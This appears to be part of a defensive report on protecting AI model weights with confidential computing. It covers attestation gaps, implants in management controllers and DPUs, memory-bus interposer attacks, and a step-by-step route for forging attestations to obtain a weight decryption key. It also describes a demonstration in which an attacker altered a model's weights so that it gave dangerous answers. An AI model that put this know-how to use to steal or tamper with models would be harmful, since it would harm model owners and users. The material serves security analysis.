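NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential VM, so the measurements of the VM's image cover it. The GPU measures its own firmware, and a verifier compares the results with expected values that NVIDIA publishes. When eight H100s run in Protected PCIe mode, the measurements also cover the switches that connect them.

These checks should stop a thief who alters the firmware between NVIDIA and the data centre. The GPU accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature, and altered firmware would give different measurements. This protection depends on the signature check working, and AMD's EntrySign flaw showed that a manufacturer can get such a check wrong.

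Attestation can't detect malicious code that came from NVIDIA. The company writes the firmware, signs it and publishes the expected values, so an implant added before release would have a valid signature and the right measurements. An employee, an intruder, or NVIDIA itself under a government order could add one. The hardware's owner has no practical way to look for it because the firmware's source code is closed.

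Signing keys can also leak. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Windows software. Those certificates weren't for GPU firmware, but a thief with the firmware signing key could get a GPU to run malicious firmware. The measurements would still differ from the published ones unless the thief could also sign a false manifest. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by keeping the firmware and manifest keys apart and requiring several people to approve each signature, but the model's owner has to trust that they do.

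Letting outside reviewers inspect the firmware, as Intel did with its TDX module, would partly address the risk of supply-chain implants. Reviewers who can also rebuild the firmware from source can check that the published measurement matches the code they are reviewing.

### Management controllers and network processors

A modern AI server often has a data processing unit (DPU) in addition to its remote management controller. The DPU is a processor on the network card that takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor. Both the DPU and the controller run their own firmware, and neither normally appears in a confidential VM's attestation.

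Management controllers have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used make of this firmware that let a remote attacker bypass the login. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was reportedly the first management controller flaw on the list.

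An implant in a server's management controller can remain after the customer who installed it has left. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, demonstrated this in 2019 with an attack called Cloudborne. A thief could rent a whole server, infect its controller and give the server back. The implant would still be there after the cloud company reinstalled the operating system and rented the machine to an AI company.

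Signed firmware doesn't always prevent this. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the CanSecWest security conference, Lyakhov and Michael showed how to bypass the start-up signature checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They used the bypass to install what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. From the DPU, they could attack the host's memory directly.

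Some of these devices can now produce their own attestations. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how an administrator can check the identity and firmware of a BlueField card's management controller against values in NVIDIA's documentation. But the administrator works for the cloud company, and the owner of the weights may never see the result. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, reports that NVIDIA is working with other developers on a combined attestation for processors, GPUs, network devices and storage.

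A confidential VM treats these unattested devices as untrusted, so an implant in one has roughly the same access as a compromised hypervisor. It could read the weights only by exploiting a flaw in the isolation.

### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published research, carried out with NVIDIA, in which it changed an AI model's answers by attacking the server the model ran on. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

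According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker needs control of the DPU or the management controller, and certain protective settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the code and data in the server's memory. The researchers used this access to corrupt a model, but a thief could presumably use it to copy one.

Ordinary security tools run on the main processor and watch its files and programs, so they have little view of what a DPU does to memory. Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) says the compromise was not visible to traditional security controls. Checking the model file wouldn't have helped either. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's description of an "integrity gap" between the file that passed verification and the state of the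 running model.

Attestation has a similar gap, because NVIDIA says it typically happens only once, at start-up. After that, memory isolation should protect the weights. The demonstration tested that isolation only if confidential mode was on, and neither Kalaycı nor 何 says whether it was. It was probably off, since the attack required disabled protections and a DPU shouldn't be able to read or usefully change a confidential VM's private memory. NVIDIA's response also suggests it was off, since a spokesperson told reporters that strong memory access protections effectively block this path.

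If so, the research is good evidence that a server without confidential computing is exposed to its own network card, but it isn't evidence that confidential computing fails. It is also a reason to check that the protections are on, which a key-release policy can do for the confidential VM and the GPUs.

Both companies have security products to sell. Eclypsium's product checks AI servers for tampered firmware and counterfeit parts, and the company joined NVIDIA's start-up programme in December 2025. NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the same time as the research. But Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host's operating system and drivers as the easiest target, which a thief could attack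 without compromising a DPU.

### Chips altered in manufacture or transit

Attestation protects well against a thief who swaps a processor or GPU for a fake during delivery. The fake has no private key certified by the manufacturer, so it can't sign a valid attestation.

Attestation does not catch a malicious circuit in a genuine chip, because it hashes firmware and settings but not the transistors. If someone at the factory changes the design before the chip receives its keys, the chip will still have a real certificate and report the right measurements. Confidential computing therefore leaves this route open for implants below the level that the system measures.

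Such a change could be very small. Georg Becker and colleagues worked out in 2013 how to weaken a processor's random number generator by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding any circuitry. The chip would look normal under most inspections, and its output would pass standard tests for randomness. In their example, numbers that should have had 2¹²⁸ possible values had only 2³².

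A confidential VM is unusually dependent on that generator, because the untrusted host can influence most other sources of randomness. Suppose the serving image uses it to create the temporary key pair that protects the data key. A thief who has recorded the exchange with the key service could try every possible value. At a million tries a second, this would take:

2³² ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4,295 seconds, or about 72 minutes

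With the data key and a copy of the encrypted file, the thief would have the weights. Every attestation would have been correct.

Owners can do little about this themselves. Eclypsium's product lists the components of a new server and looks for tampered or counterfeit ones. It may catch a substituted part, but not altered transistors in a genuine one. Laboratories can take sample chips apart and photograph the layers, but this destroys the samples and reveals little about the chips the owner uses. Such an attack would take years and require someone inside the chip's design or manufacture, probably with a government's help. Fitting a device to a finished server is far easier because it takes only a few minutes alone with the machine.

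## What can a thief with physical access take?

How much a thief can gain from physical access depends on the server. The thief might steal a server that is switched off, open one that is in service, take a server's chips apart in a laboratory, or attack a machine they bought themselves. Stealing a switched-off server yields little. An attack on the thief's own machine is the biggest danger, because it may let them forge evidence that gets a key service to release the key to a model running elsewhere.

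### A server that is switched off

A server's working memory needs power to keep its contents. In the one-terabyte example, each of the 16 GPUs holds about 62.5 gigabytes of weights, which disappear soon after a thief unplugs the server. The drives hold only the encrypted file, as long as the serving image never saved a readable copy.

Memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power if they are chilled, and in 2008 researchers used this to read memory from ordinary computers. With a confidential VM, the chilled modules would contain only encrypted data. The key is inside the processor, which creates a new one when it restarts. GPU memory isn't encrypted, but it sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, so a thief can't simply move it to another machine.

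Confidential computing therefore closes this route for powered-off hardware. The thief still controls a server with genuine processors and GPUs whose permanent secrets are intact, so the owner of the weights should stop the key service from accepting those chips as soon as anyone notices the theft.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

While a server is running, a thief who listens to the wires between the processor and a memory module records only encrypted data. But Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both use deterministic encryption. With K for the memory key, a for the address and P for the original data, the encrypted result is:

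C = E(K, a, P)

This formula includes nothing that changes with each write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees only two different encrypted values there. If the observer can work out what one of them means, they can read every later answer without the key.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness against the software that signs Intel's attestations. For each signature, the software chooses a new secret number, splits it into small pieces, and uses each piece to select an entry to read from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the software filled the table, then matched them with what it read later. If each piece has four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

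That number is supposed to be used once and forgotten, but it also protects the permanent signing key. For a message with hash h, signing key d and secret number k, a signature consists of two public values, r and s, where:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to find the key:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

(Both calculations use remainders after division by a fixed number.) Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

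The same method would not work well on the weights themselves. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as a way to build a dictionary for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. The processor encrypts memory 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary. A thief who can only observe memory traffic would do better to target the data key, which is 32 bytes long and decrypts the whole terabyte.

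Intel and AMD chose deterministic encryption to protect much more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for PCs covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. The PC design encrypted every write differently and resisted this kind of attack, but Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

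### Four attacks on server memory

Intercepting a server's memory traffic used to be expensive. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed that someone with physical access could learn secrets from the pattern of memory addresses a TEE used. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such equipment. Researchers have since carried out stronger attacks with much cheaper equipment.

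They use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs false SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
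| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | A key that signs false Intel attestations, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | The memory of a TDX confidential VM, and false measurements in genuine attestations |

WireTap observes traffic without altering it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain networks. They joined the test version of one, Secret Network, with a false attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. A weight thief would want something similar from a key service.

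Battering RAM interferes with memory as well as observing it. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in a memory module, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they control. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which KU Leuven says can leave no trace. The same group published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, using equipment that SecurityWeek prices at $10. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM with software updates, but Battering RAM gets around those fixes.

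Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. If so, neither attack would work on the servers in the one-terabyte example, because H100 machines generally use newer processors with DDR5. But Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail, and NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 machine uses fourth-generation Xeons.

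Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's developers had already written the signing code to resist timing attacks. Those processors also have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the wires.

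TEE.fail used second-hand laboratory equipment that needed the memory to run below normal speed, which a watchful operator might notice. DDRop works with the memory at full speed. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that a person can install their device in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack in software. The $159 covers the parts for one device in an order of ten, but not assembly or research.

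DDRop exploits a different weakness from TEE.fail. The processor can check that data in memory decrypts correctly, but not that it is the latest version. The attacker's device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker chose. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to tamper with the tables that record which memory belongs to which confidential VM. They could then switch another VM into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and undo their changes. Each attempt to turn on debugging had a 50 per cent chance of success, and the victim's attestation looked the same afterwards.

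TDX has an optional setting, cryptographic integrity, that blocks this attack on another VM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the researchers could read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. Weight owners should therefore ask for cryptographic integrity, although it doesn't stop every use of DDRop.

In the one-terabyte example, a thief who could read the confidential VM's memory could probably get the weights. Even if the serving image had wiped the data key, the GPU driver's keys would remain in memory, and a thief who had recorded the encrypted transfer to the GPUs could use them to decrypt it. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not try this with a large model, but a model's size would not protect it, so this route is open to a capable thief who also controls the host's software.

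The thief would still have to interrupt the service. Technicians normally switch a server off before they touch its memory modules, which clears the weights from memory before the thief can install the device. The thief then needs the server to restart, pass attestation and receive the key again.

### One machine that can impersonate any other

A thief doesn't have to enter a data centre to use these attacks. They can buy a server with a suitable processor and work on it at home for as long as they like. That server has never held the weights, but its attestation key can be just as useful.

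SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a small Intel-signed program that holds a key unique to the processor. Intel certifies that key, which then certifies the key that signs attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted the unique key and used it to certify a signing key of their own. They could then sign any attestation they liked on any computer, without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that this took about 15 minutes, and that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements but received Intel's highest status, UpToDate.

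Suppose the owner of the one-terabyte model uses a key service that accepts the approved serving image on any genuine, updated Intel processor. A thief with an extracted key could:

1. copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage
2. ask the key service for a challenge
3. sign an attestation that lists the approved image's measurements and the thief's own temporary public key
4. decrypt the reply and use the data key to read the weights on an ordinary computer.

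The key service could run its checks correctly and still release the weight decryption key to a thief. Intel could revoke the processor's certificate, but only after learning that someone had extracted the attestation key, and a criminal who spent a thousand dollars on equipment has no reason to reveal that.

The forged attestation doesn't give the thief the encrypted file or a connection to the key service. If the owner also requires a login and accepts requests only from the data centre's network, the thief needs a stolen login and access to that network too. The earlier examples of stolen service credentials suggest that a determined thief can overcome this obstacle.

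AMD processors keep their attestation keys in a separate security processor instead of main memory, which is probably why TEE.fail did not extract them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor based on Zen 3, derives its attestation keys. The attack used only software and exploited flaws in the security processor and in the circuits that control access to the chip's fuses. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version, so someone with the seed could presumably sign as a fully updated chip. Milan came out in 2021 and uses DDR4, but a key service that accepts any AMD processor would accept it too.

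DDRop lets an attacker obtain a false attestation without extracting a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a confidential VM with a back door in it, then replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted VM. When they requested an attestation, Intel's software signed the false measurement. This worked even with TDX's stronger memory protection, because the records they changed belonged to their own VM.

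### Borrowing a GPU's report

A key service for a large model also requires evidence that the weights will go to a GPU in confidential mode. Chuang and colleagues passed this check without breaking an NVIDIA chip by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's tools for running software in TDX confidential VMs. One was a chat interface for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

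The GPU's report was genuine, but it did not identify the confidential VM that was supposed to be using the GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as explaining that NVIDIA relies on the confidential VM as its "trust anchor". A thief who can forge the VM's evidence needs only a genuine report from some GPU, perhaps one rented for an hour.

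Later designs tie the two reports together. PAL\*M, for instance, puts the GPU's evidence inside the confidential VM's signed report. This doesn't protect against TEE.fail, because a thief who can sign the VM's report can put any GPU's evidence inside it.

A better repair would be for the key service to encrypt the data key with a public key from the GPU's own signed report. Only the GPU that produced the report could then decrypt the data key, so a borrowed report would be useless. This would take a substantial change to NVIDIA's current design, in which the confidential VM receives the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU. In the meantime, the owner has to make sure the VM's evidence comes from a trustworthy machine.

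### Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix. Intel says that TEE.fail does not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. It gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

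Intel and AMD have consistently disclaimed full protection against physical attackers in their documentation. AMD points to a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Chuang and colleagues cite several older documents from both companies.

The researchers reply that this exclusion conflicts with why people use the technology. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and the cloud provider has physical access to the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) likewise describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, made a more practical objection in Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025): "We don't know where the hardware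 is."

Genkin's objection is the most important one for model weights. Intel and AMD can reasonably expect a data centre to restrict physical access, and their security promises depend on it. But an ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a chip is in a data centre, so the key service can't check that this condition is met. The Confidential Computing Consortium's distinction between basic and sophisticated physical attacks also seems less convincing now, since a device that costs less than €50 doesn't seem sophisticated.

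### Probing a GPU in a laboratory

GPU memory looks like an even better target, because confidential mode leaves the weights there unencrypted. Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting the weights would slow the GPU down far too much, because it reads them every time it processes a token. They warn that hardware probing could recover weights from GPU memory even with confidential mode on.

They do not demonstrate this, and it would be much harder than attacking a processor's memory. Server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so a technician can remove one and fit something between it and the socket. An H100's memory chips are stacked beside the GPU inside a sealed package and connected to it by microscopic wires in a layer of silicon, 5,120 of them for data alone. A thief would have to open the package, reach enough of these wires and record very fast signals from them, all without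 stopping the GPU, because the weights are lost if the chip loses power.

Each GPU in the example also holds only a sixteenth of the model, so a thief would have to probe two GPUs successfully to get the tenth of a model that RAND advises treating as worth stealing. A government laboratory might manage that, but it would probably find it easier to attack the processor's memory, bribe an administrator or exploit a flaw in the inference server.

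A laboratory is more useful for extracting a chip's permanent secrets. The fuses that store an H100's identity key keep their contents without power, so a thief can take as long as they need, even if they ruin a few GPUs. With that key, they could sign false GPU reports instead of borrowing real ones. The attack on AMD's EPYC Milan obtained the equivalent secret without a laboratory.

Manufacturers can build chips that resist this kind of handling. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks (announcement reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Versal chips are adaptive chips for specialised equipment, not server processors or data-centre GPUs. Comparable protection for an eight-GPU server would have to cover the processors,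 their memory modules and the links between them.

### Accepting only registered machines

The owner's best defence against forged evidence is to accept evidence only from particular chips, rather than from any genuine chip. Chuang and colleagues recommend this and say that several blockchain projects are implementing it. If each server in the one-terabyte example has two processors, the owner needs to list only four.

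TEE Anchor, Sakurai's certificate scheme from September 2026, works even against a thief who has extracted an attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the identifier of the chip it came from, and the thief can't change the certificate. An attestation forged on the thief's server therefore carries the identifier of the thief's chip, which the organisation never approved.

Sakurai chose to register chip identifiers instead of attestation keys because the keys change with every relevant firmware update. An organisation with 10,000 processors would otherwise have to issue 10,000 new certificates each time.

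| What the thief does | Policy that accepts any genuine chip | Policy that accepts only registered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signs false evidence with a key from their own server | Thief gets the key | Key service refuses |
| Puts a false measurement in their own server's attestation | Thief gets the key | Key service refuses |
| Fits a device to a registered server | Thief may get the key or the weights | Thief may get the key or the weights |

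For TEE Anchor, Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's machines, that the organisation buys its hardware through safe channels, and that its staff register only machines they control. The scheme also depends on the serving software having no exploitable flaws, which is a strong assumption for an inference server.

The assumption about buying matters because a thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key, and sell the server second-hand to a hosting company. If the company registered the processor, the thief could forge evidence from an approved chip without further physical access. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation data before putting it into service. Intel's competing scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, has an advantage here because its identifier changes with this reset, so evidence under the old identifier fails. Sakurai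 lists resettable identifiers as future work.

Cloud customers depend on what their provider is willing to sign. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest providers:

- Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a VM is running in its cloud. But the hardware's own measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system, and outsiders can't match that software to its published source.
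- Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself, so they identify the operator clearly. They also depend entirely on Amazon.
- Google passes on Intel's attestation without adding a signature that ties the processor to a Google building. The essay's author says that anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix when the essay appeared.

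Rezabek (2026) points out that Google does sign certificates for its virtual TPMs, which are software versions of a chip that stores keys and signs statements about a computer. The Data Center Execution Assurance system links such a certificate to the TEE's attestation, so the owner could check that the VM is in Google's cloud. However, the check takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with roughly 5 for TEE Anchor, and attackers could also exploit any weakness in the TPM.

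Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance keep a shared public register of chips and their locations. They may visit a machine in person before adding it, and a majority has to approve each addition. This suits blockchain networks whose members don't trust one another. For a company that rents two servers from one provider, a list of four identifiers in its key-release policy could be enough.

### Guarding the registered machines

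Registration lets the key service identify which building a server belongs to, but the building's security has to keep thieves out. The large cloud companies take this seriously. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An outsider carrying an interposer is unlikely to get past these controls.

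An employee might carry out a physical attack. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff as possible attackers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add contractors, people who handle the hardware in transit, and governments that can compel access. Better locks wouldn't protect an owner from the government of the country where the servers are. The Ritual engineer argues that fitting a device is a "loud" attack because several people would have to know about it, and that a secret legal order to the cloud company would be quieter. The engineer also speculates that a government could demand chip keys from Intel or AMD with a national security letter, of which the US government issued over 11,000 in 2023. Those letters cover only certain customer records, so a demand for keys would need some other legal power.

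Fitting an interposer normally involves an outage, so the owner could treat every unplanned restart as a possible break-in and have the key service withhold the key until two people have inspected the server. Locked racks, numbered seals and sensors that record when someone opens the case would make the inspection quicker and more reliable. Since DDRop runs at full speed and the victim's attestation can look normal, the owner shouldn't expect software to detect the device.

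The burden of these inspections grows with the fleet. If each server restarts unexpectedly twice a year, the two servers in the example need four inspections a year. A fleet of 1,000 would need 2,000, or more than five a day, and staff who find nothing for months will start to skip inspections.

Spreading a model across more sites also gives a thief more chances. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of a successful physical attack, and the sites are independent. With 100 sites, the chance of at least one theft is:

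1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

Every site that runs a model needs the same weights, so a thief only has to succeed at one. The owner of a particularly valuable model might therefore keep it in a few well-guarded buildings and accept slower responses for distant customers.

Private models on customers' own premises are the hardest case. The customer's servers are on the approved list, the customer controls the host, and nobody will stop the customer's technicians from opening the servers. NVIDIA's promise that the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights doesn't hold against a customer who is willing to use an attack like DDRop. With such a customer, the provider could insist that the servers stay in a locked cage guarded by an outside firm, or send a less valuable model instead of its best one.
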